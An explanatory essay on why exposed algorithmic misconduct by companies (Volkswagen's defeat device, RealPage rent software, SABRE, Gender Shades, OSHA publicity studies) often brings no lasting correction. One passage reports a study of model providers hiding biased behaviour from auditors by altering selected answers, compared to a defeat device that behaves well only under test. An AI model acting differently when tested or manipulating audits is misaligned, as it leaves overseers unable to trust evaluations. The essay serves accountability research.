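# Why exposed algorithmic misconduct often produces no lasting consequence

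## What exposed algorithmic misconduct is and why exposure is expected to correct it

Companies use software to control engines, set prices, order search results and decide which posts people see. Outsiders rarely know how this software works. Some companies have used it in ways that broke the law or contradicted what they had told regulators and users. Algorithmic misconduct means either of these uses. Exposure happens when evidence of what the software does reaches the public through a test, a leak, a lawsuit, press reporting or the company's own disclosure.

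Many people expect exposure to end the misconduct because they think customers, courts and regulators will make the company stop once the public knows. Some exposed companies stopped for good, others paid and carried on, and some neither paid nor stopped. Artificial intelligence makes it more important to know whether exposure works, because a developer whose system turns out to be misaligned (pursuing aims or using means that the developer did not intend and would reject) may also need outside pressure before fixing it.

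### Four kinds of case

A new car has to pass an official exhaust test before its maker may sell it. A defeat device is software or hardware that weakens the car's emission controls outside the conditions of the test, though the exact legal definition varies by jurisdiction. The best-known example is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected the test, ran the full controls only during the test, and let the cars emit nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard on the road.

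Pricing software recommends prices based on market data. Algorithmic price coordination occurs when competitors' prices move together because they use the same software or share data. US prosecutors alleged that RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, caused such coordination among landlords by using their confidential data. Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, reports that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations and RealPage believes its use of the data has lowered rents.

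A company that runs a ranking can place its own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit, a practice now called self-preferencing. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were booking flights through SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the airline's staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen. A group inside the company then picked sorting criteria that favored American's flights, until the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

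Content moderation covers removing posts, suspending accounts and, less visibly, showing a post to fewer people. In December 2022, journalists with access to Twitter's internal communications published the Twitter Files. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) conclude in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that Twitter suspended accounts and reduced the visibility of posts without a clear and transparent process. The Facebook Files, internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021, raised similar questions about Facebook.

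These cases differ in how easily an outsider can check the output against a standard. Exhaust emissions can be measured against a legal limit. A high rent looks the same whether software coordinated it or apartments were scarce. To call a ranking unfair, a critic needs some account of what should have ranked first on merit. Moderation is probably the hardest to check, because each decision affects one account or post at a time and no agreed number separates a fair policy from an unfair one.

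### Exposure and a finding of wrongdoing

Exposure gives the public evidence of what software does, but any wrongdoing by the company stays "alleged" until the company admits it or a court or regulator finds it. Volkswagen's case moved fairly quickly. According to the EPA's timeline, the agency alleged a violation in September 2015, Volkswagen signed a first civil settlement in June 2016, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

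ProPublica reporters described RealPage's role in rent-setting in 2022, federal prosecutors sued the company in 2024, and the two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents the deal as ending anticompetitive practices. Rico reports that RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the settlement. Once a court enters such a settlement as a binding order, it becomes a consent judgment, which can change what a company does without deciding whether it broke the law.

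Authorities can also reach different conclusions about similar conduct. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation of Google's search practices because, as The Next Web reported in *Google comes out all but in the clear* (2013), the evidence did not show that Google lacked a legitimate reason to display its own content so prominently. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). The judges held, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, that Google's particular conduct was discriminatory and fell outside competition on the merits, but they did not treat self-preferencing as unlawful in general.

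Some exposed behaviour breaks no rule. In 2012 a group of YouTube uploaders discovered that they could gain views and advertising money by giving their videos suggestive thumbnails and marking them as "responses" to popular topical clips. Sandvig and colleagues find nothing illegal in how YouTube's algorithm handled this and no ill intent among its designers, but they argue that an algorithm that links political news to such videos deserves public scrutiny. Researchers often use criteria this broad. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 algorithm audits, Bandy (2021) counts a behaviour as problematic if it causes or might cause harm. Misconduct is a narrower category because it requires a broken rule or a false statement.

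SABRE is hard to place on either side of that line. American's president acknowledged the bias, telling Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. Antitrust investigators took an interest, but the response Sandvig and colleagues describe was a new rule. From 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to give anyone who asked the criteria used to order flights and the weight of each.

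A company that continues a lawful practice has not escaped correction, so counting it as a failure overstates how often exposure fails. It would also be wrong to treat a settlement without admission as an acquittal, since the parties settled before anyone ruled on the allegations.

### How outsiders learn what hidden software does

An external audit is a test of an algorithm by people who do not work for its owner. The auditors in Bandy's review collected outputs directly, recruited users, simulated users or examined code. Bandy considers code audits underexplored. Leaks, whistleblowers and court documents supply a different type of evidence.

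The simplest approach is to measure outputs. This can mean sampling a car's exhaust on the road, or sending a website many queries and recording the answers, which is known as scraping. Measuring outputs works best when the company has made a categorical public statement that a few results can contradict. Sandvig and colleagues describe how, in 2010, the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google Health always came first in his searches for health terms, although Google had said it would never hard-code such placements.

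Measurement is much less effective at identifying causes. Twitter's own researchers withheld the personalised timeline from a control group and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones. Meßmer and Degeling note that even with a proper experiment and inside access, the study gave no insight into why. A later outside study suggested that more people interact with the right-wing posts, some of them to mock the posts.

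Another problem is that the system's owner supplies the answers an auditor checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes how an owner can hide unequal treatment of two groups from an auditor who sees only the system's responses, by changing a few chosen answers. The fewer members of the smaller group the auditor tests, the fewer answers the owner has to change. A defeat device exploits the same weakness by making a car behave well while it is being tested.

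Simulated users, or "sock puppets", are programs that imitate people. In one study that Meßmer and Degeling describe, researchers trained 100,000 of them on YouTube by having each watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. They concluded that the recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, towards increasingly radical material. The method is attractive because, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out, researchers can carefully vary the inputs, much as they do when they send employers matched fake job applications. But the puppets behave as their makers assume people behave, some platforms may detect them and respond differently, and most platforms forbid them. In 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that even scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US computer-fraud statute, which the Supreme Court has since narrowed.

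Audits that rely on real users don't have to guess how people behave. Users can donate records of what a platform showed them, but volunteers seldom represent everyone, and without a controlled comparison it is hard to tell what caused a pattern. Users also find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, then built on each other's trials to check the pattern. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. The paper divides such efforts into four phases: someone notices a problem, others learn of it, users form and test explanations, and "ideally" the company fixes it.

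Internal documents can show what staff knew and what they chose to do about it, which a system's outputs cannot. In court, that often matters more than additional measurements of those outputs would. But Meßmer and Degeling warn that outsiders find leaks hard to verify, and a leaked procedure may no longer be in use. Publication can also hurt bystanders. Low-ranking employees whose details appeared in the Twitter Files faced online harassment. Court documents are usually easier to authenticate, but most become public only after someone has sued, and a settlement tends to stop further disclosure.

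Source code usually doesn't settle what an algorithm does. Sandvig and colleagues observe that no large program contains a line instructing it to discriminate, and that what a program does depends on the data it receives. Part of the ranking code of Reddit, a discussion site, was public, and expert programmers still disagreed openly about what it did.

The European Union has instead tried to give researchers a legal right to data through its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. A portal for requesting non-public data under the act opened in October 2025. But *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations showing that platforms delay or refuse requests even for publicly available data, and *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that vetted researchers received a partial and distorted view, narrower than what ordinary users can see by browsing. The European Commission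 fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching transparency rules. The US government now backs Elon Musk's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, Executive Digest reported in *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

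### The expectation as an argument

The belief that exposure corrects misconduct rests on six premises:

1. Outsiders can prove the conduct.
2. The conduct breaks a rule.
3. Being caught costs the company more than the conduct earned.
4. Someone can withhold what the company needs.
5. A real fix exists, and outsiders can check it.
6. The fix outlasts public attention.

If all six hold, exposure should lead to a lasting correction, meaning a change that stops the exposed behaviour and is still in force years later.

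Proof of misconduct and a rule prohibiting it turn a news story into a case that the company can lose. Cost and leverage give the company a reason to change, and one can exist without the other. A regulator may impose a large fine on a company whose users have nowhere else to go, while a company that faces no fine may give way because its advertisers leave or an agency refuses it a licence to sell. A company that is willing to change also needs an alternative practice to adopt. Outsiders then need a way to tell whether its behaviour has improved or it has only become better at passing the test, and someone has to keep checking after reporters have moved on.

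The argument can still hold when a premise fails, if something else takes its place. If no rule forbids the conduct, officials can write one, as the Aeronautics Board did for flight displays and as California and New York did with laws against rent-setting software, signed in October 2025. If outsiders cannot prove what happened, an employee or the company itself may supply the evidence. If the fine is too small to matter, a court order may still force the company to change.

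Still, with six requirements, at least one can often fail even if each usually holds. If, for illustration, each held independently in 80% of cases, all six would hold in 0.8<sup>6</sup> of cases, or about 26%. If a substitute made up for half of the failures, each requirement would be met in 90% of cases, and all six in about 53%. The requirements are unlikely to be independent in practice. Strong proof makes a heavy fine easier to impose and gives customers a better reason to leave, so successes probably cluster, in which case multiplying the probabilities understates how often all six hold together.

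Past audits give some reason to doubt this expectation. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Auditors who have no contract with the company often struggle to get the information they need, and they risk retaliation when they publish. The following sections test each premise because the remedy depends on which one failed. For example, a larger fine does nothing where nobody could prove the conduct.

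## Penalty, correction and lasting correction, and how often each follows

A penalty for a company's conduct and an end to that conduct can each happen without the other. Three invented cases illustrate this.

- A delivery app keeps part of the tips that customers leave for drivers. A regulator fines the company $2 million. Keeping the tips earns $10 million a year, and the company carries on.
- A hotel-booking site promises to rank hotels by guest ratings but puts the hotels that pay it more commission first. A researcher publishes the evidence and the site changes its ranking within a week. The researcher repeats the searches and finds that ratings now decide the order. Nobody fines or sues the site.
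- A social network denies that it hides political posts. A leak shows that it does. The network switches the filter off, and outside testers confirm it. Two years later it introduces a similar filter under another name.

The delivery company was penalized but made no correction. The booking site made a correction without being penalized, and that correction will count as lasting if the site still ranks by ratings years from now. The social network made a correction that did not last.

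### A scale for scoring cases

Each outcome can get a score from 0 to 2.

| Score | Penalty | Correction | Lasting correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loss | The behaviour continues | The behaviour came back |
| 1 | A loss smaller than the conduct earned, or one that nobody can compare with the earnings | The company announced a change, or made it only in some places | The change is less than three years old, or nobody has checked it recently |
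| 2 | A loss larger than the conduct earned | Someone outside the company confirmed that the behaviour stopped | Someone checked after at least three years and found the change still in force |

A question mark means that evidence is missing, and a dash in the final column means that there was no correction. The delivery company scores 1/0/–, the booking site 0/2/1 and the social network 0/2/0.

The three-year threshold is arbitrary. It gives press attention time to fade, but no change made after December 2023 can score a 2 for duration by December 2026. That rules out a 2 for much of what AI developers have done about their chatbots.

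The scores don't measure guilt, so each one needs the case's legal status beside it: alleged, settled without admission, admitted, or found by a court or regulator. A correction score of 0 counts as a failure of exposure only if there was misconduct to correct.

### What follows a publicised incident

No study has scored a large set of cases this way, but several have counted the responses that the press reported after AI incidents. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,060 entries from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. The researchers derived ten types of response by reading a sample of 200 entries. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read each incident's summary and linked articles and record which responses the text mentioned and who took them.

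| Response | Incidents | Share | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments (101) |
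| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Law or policy change | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Product or feature withdrawn | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

Xiao and colleagues also group the ten types under four goals. They find acknowledgment in 54% of incidents, attribution of responsibility in 47%, remedy in 15% and reform in 28%. The first two categories include weaker responses than their names suggest. "Acknowledgment" includes a company's denials, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. "Attribution" requires only that someone opened an investigation or filed a lawsuit, whatever the outcome.

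The 28% for reform also overstates how often systems were corrected. It must include content removals and recalls, because the other three types of reform add up to only 238 incidents, or 22%. Deleting a fake image removes one output but may leave the system unchanged. Design changes and withdrawals come closer to correction, and together they cover at most 159 incidents, or 15%. Some recalls also come closer, as when Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and dropped its "Assertive" driving mode.

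Regulators imposed most of the penalties, while companies made nearly all the design changes. This is probably one reason why an incident often leads to a penalty or a correction but not both. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many incidents brought both, so it is unclear from their counts whether a fine makes a design change more likely.

To measure the model's accuracy, three researchers labelled 20 incidents for each type of response, half with the response and half without. The model's labels matched theirs for 87% of the responses and 79% of the people or organisations responsible. That is accurate enough to establish that statements far outnumber withdrawals, but the small percentages are much less reliable. If the model wrongly reported a withdrawal in 5% of the incidents that had none, it would produce about 50 false cases, more than the 47 withdrawals it found in total.

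*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found legal action more often. It began with 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and used one news article for each entry. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses in each article and gave the entry up to five labels. The model found no response in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. Removing those entries, and nine more because of a formatting fault, left 6,893.

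Among entries in which somebody responded, 19.5–25.2% mention a restriction, such as a company disabling a feature or pausing a product, depending on the collection. Legal or enforcement action appears in 33.5–44.6%, and denial in 3.3–4.4%. Restriction would fall to roughly 14–18% of all 9,705 entries, close to the 15% ceiling for design changes and withdrawals in the AIAAIC study, though the categories differ.

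The enforcement figure includes newly filed lawsuits and open investigations, so it is not a penalty rate. Some of these cases are against users of AI. In one New York case, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Denial, on the other hand, is probably more common than 3–4%, because a company that stays silent or stalls seldom gives reporters anything to write about.

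Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's answers. Of all the labels that either person chose, both chose 66%. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 76% and 81%, so they vary no more than human judgement does. But the people and the model all worked from the category names without definitions. A separate check compared 375 extracted statements with their source articles and found 87% faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, which can make an allegation read as fact.

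Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their labels are based on press reports, including reports of promises, and that nobody verified whether the companies followed through. The technology site CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles after readers found errors in them, but in February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Anyone who coded only the January announcement would have recorded a correction.

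A product's return counts as a relapse only if the violations return with it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access after remedying several of the violations that the authority had identified.

Counts of official responses can differ by a factor of ten depending on the definition used. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Only 48 had a tagged response. Most of the tagged reports (97%) did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a proactive, public acknowledgement from the party allegedly responsible. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.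 Xiao and colleagues also count reactive statements and denials, and find them in half of all incidents.

### How campaigns get a system withdrawn

Tallies of separate responses cannot show how one leads to the next. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, reconstructed the timelines of 40 campaigns to make an organisation stop developing or using an algorithm. The owners, many of them public bodies, had abandoned 24 of the systems. The other 16 remained in use when the paper appeared. The events fell into six phases, which can repeat, overlap or drop out:

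1. **Discovery.** People learn that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a crime-prediction algorithm for over a year before a report made it public.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or by investigating the decisions behind it. In Missouri, legal-aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated how a proposed home-care algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
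3. **Dissemination.** Critics reach a wider audience. Oregon decided to drop an algorithm for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about a similar tool's use and risks drew a US senator's questions.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers, or declines to. An executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation after other users objected.
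5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone, unless a court or legislature decides first. Arkansas gave up an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home-care hours after a state court invalidated it.
6. **Death.** The owner moves away from the system and people it harmed seek redress. Most owners did not reopen the decisions that the algorithm had already made.

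Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were withdrawn quickly with those that were withdrawn slowly or survived, and identified seven factors behind the difference. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. A clearly stated purpose, such as raising rents or cutting care budgets, gave critics something to contest. A stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than an algorithm on which a whole benefits office depended. Early public notice, access for independent testers and visible criticism also helped. The last factor was regulation. A new law banning a type of system worked faster than a lawsuit under existing law, which could take years.

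Several of these factors match the assumptions behind the expectation that exposure works. Notice and access help outsiders prove the conduct, regulation prohibits it, and a system with few dependencies is easier to remedy. None of the seven explains how long a withdrawal lasts, although the cases show that duration matters.

PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police, is the clearest example. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the algorithms. Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if at least one place dropped it, so PredPol is among the 24 successes. On the scale above,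 it scores at most 1 for correction.

### Why the counts give no base rate

Johnson and colleagues picked cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and they stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new themes. They state that the list is not comprehensive. The 24 successes among their 40 cases therefore do not establish that campaigns in general have a 60% chance of success. For example, if 100 of 1,000 campaigns succeeded, a collection with 30 of the successes and 20 of the failures would show a 60% success rate, although the true rate was 10%.

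The way the cases were selected also affects the seven factors. Visible criticism appears to help, but a campaign that succeeded without publicity would have left too little documentation to be included. Press attention may well matter, as the response to the Gender Shades audit of facial recognition suggests, but these 40 cases probably exaggerate its effect.

Choosing cases by their outcome makes a success rate impossible to calculate. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) presents research on 61 automated systems, all of which governments had cancelled. These cases can help explain why governments cancel systems, but not how often they do so, because none of the systems survived criticism.

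The incident databases have their own filters, although they were not built around outcomes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and judged within scope. A US chatbot's shocking answer passes these filters easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear.

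As a result, the databases draw heavily on the United States and on large companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 47% of AIAAIC incidents took place in the United States, and that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for 6% of incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' securities filings, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. These companies attract more attention from regulators and reporters, so penalties are probably more common in the databases than among AI harms in general.

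According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the databases also rarely capture harms that accumulate over time, because they define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC further requires to be "sudden". This matters particularly for algorithmic misconduct, because software that adds a little to thousands of rents, or a ranking that moves rivals down a few places, may never produce a single event to report. The databases include harms that broke no rule, so even a complete count of responses to incidents would not show how often misconduct draws a response.

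Announced changes that never happened inflate the count of corrections, while silent fixes, which may be common, reduce it. In software security, *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) cites an estimate that the maintainers of open-source software fix more than half of its vulnerabilities without listing them in the main public databases, or long before they are listed. AI companies have a reason to do the same, because a public fix can look like an admission while a lawsuit is pending, but nobody knows whether they do.

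Popchanovska and colleagues used only the first article linked to each entry, which lowers the count further. A reporter who covers an incident in its first week can describe the company's statement, but usually not a fine or redesign that comes a year later. Their figures therefore mainly reflect early reactions.

Mandatory reporting could eventually provide a better denominator, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the existing rules do not. The European Union's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to several authorities, none of which is required to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure.

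Despite these problems, responses within the sample can still be compared. Among incidents that reached the news, companies issued statements more than four times as often as they changed a design. The gap is too large for coding errors to explain, though counting unannounced fixes could narrow it.

Nobody has produced even a rough count of lasting corrections, and repeating an old test may not show whether a correction has lasted. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of the video platform's recommendations and found that the results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. Tests that start days apart can give different results because different videos are popular. Unless the first auditors published the videos they were shown, a later team cannot tell whether TikTok changed its algorithm or its users uploaded different videos.

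## When publicity alone changes behaviour

Companies issue statements far more often than they redesign anything, but we cannot tell from counts of press reports whether the companies that did change would have done so anyway. That requires comparing them with similar companies that got less publicity, which researchers have done for face-analysis software, workplace safety, mines and restaurants. In all four, measured performance improved after the publicity, though one of the best-known results has since failed a re-examination. New York City used a law to try to produce the same effect for hiring software, but few employers published anything.

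### The companies named in Gender Shades

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The makers were IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. In some of the usual test sets, as few as 5% of the faces were darker-skinned, so a program could score well and still fail on many people. Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of parliamentarians, roughly balanced by sex and skin colour. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

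The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018, in a study called Gender Shades. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

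| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Amazon's program still misclassified 31.4% of these women and Kairos's 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

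A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that this does not prove the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as fast as the named companies from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random, adding Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit and Amazon because it promoted its software to police. The named companies might also have already been developing better versions.

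Still, the audit probably contributed a good deal to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Microsoft said it had changed its training data and testing. Accuracy also improved most for the group the audit had singled out.

The size of the gains depends partly on how errors are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, against 17% in the follow-up, because it left out every answer with a confidence score below 99%. The companies did not have the original photographs, but the published paper described the test well enough for them to build a similar one and tune their programs to it.

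The improvement may not extend to other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of them on judging whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial equity, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners had been citing the Gender Shades audit for two years, but the protests make it hard to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

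On the 0–2 scale, Microsoft and Megvii score close to 2 for correction, and IBM is closer to 1. None can score 2 for duration on this evidence, because the retest came only six months after publication. IBM's withdrawal also prevents outsiders from running the test on its product again.

### Workplace-safety press releases

The strongest evidence that publicity works comes from workplace safety rather than software. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA told most of its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce these cutoffs publicly.

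An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but more likely to end up in the local paper. The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others nearby. A fuller draft, Johnson (2017), sets out the calculation for workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres:

1. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 26 percentage points.
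2. In later inspections, neighbours of employers just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations on average than neighbours of employers just below it.
3. If press releases explain the whole difference, one release prevents 0.45 / 0.26, or about 1.7, violations per inspection.
4. Neighbours of employers just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction is 73%.

The result held up in several checks. Johnson tested other penalty amounts as imaginary cutoffs and found no effect at any of them. Before 2009, the $40,000 cutoff made a difference only in the regions that already used it. Serious accidents fell too. Inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations were 47% less common around employers just above the cutoff, although this estimate is less certain because such accidents are rare.

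According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft's estimate was 40 or more. The difference probably arises mostly because the draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, while the effect reaches employers up to 50 kilometres away. The 73% estimate is a better guide than either number because it doesn't depend on how many nearby workplaces one counts.

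Employers responded only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions by letting workers decline to pay them. With either measure, employers in weak-union areas did not improve. Johnson reasons that workers who learn of a danger can demand changes only if they have some bargaining power. Customers can also pressure employers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

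The evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. Neighbours still had fewer violations three years after a press release, but an early draft, Johnson (2014), found that the effects weakened the longer the policy had been running. Both could be true if employers learn about the risk of publicity from the first press release in a town but learn nothing new from the twentieth.

Two features limit what this study implies for exposed companies. First, its main result concerns the neighbours of the publicised employers. The publicised employers also seem to have improved, but Johnson had few repeat inspections of them and calls that finding suggestive. Second, the study isolates the effect of publicity only among employers that OSHA had already inspected, found in violation of a written rule and fined.

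### Mine records and restaurant grades

US mine operators report their injuries and safety citations to a federal agency, which posts them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat this information in their financial reports. The law made no new information public, so any change in behaviour had to come from more people noticing what was already available. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC.

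According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced citations by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%. The pressure appears to have come from investors. When a company disclosed an "imminent danger" order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The comparison is weaker than Johnson's because mining companies that file with the SEC differ from private ones in more ways than employers on either side of a $40,000 fine differ from each other. The effect is also much smaller, though companies that had already published their records had less left to expose.

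Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The grades raised hygiene scores by about 5% and, by Jin and Leslie's estimate, cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

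The hospital figure mattered because inspectors, who award the scores, might have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away. Fewer sick people would mean that kitchens really were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

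Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from five years to 26, and the result no longer held. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, and cases there were already falling when it did. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but they report no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California.

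Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and score results. The grades probably changed where people ate, and restaurants had a reason to care about them. But without the hospital result, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports that hygiene grading led to grade inflation in San Diego.

A later experiment in San Francisco supports the claim that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores there reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An explicit warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second.

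### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested each tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The law's supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to switch to fairer tools.

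The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may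 be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

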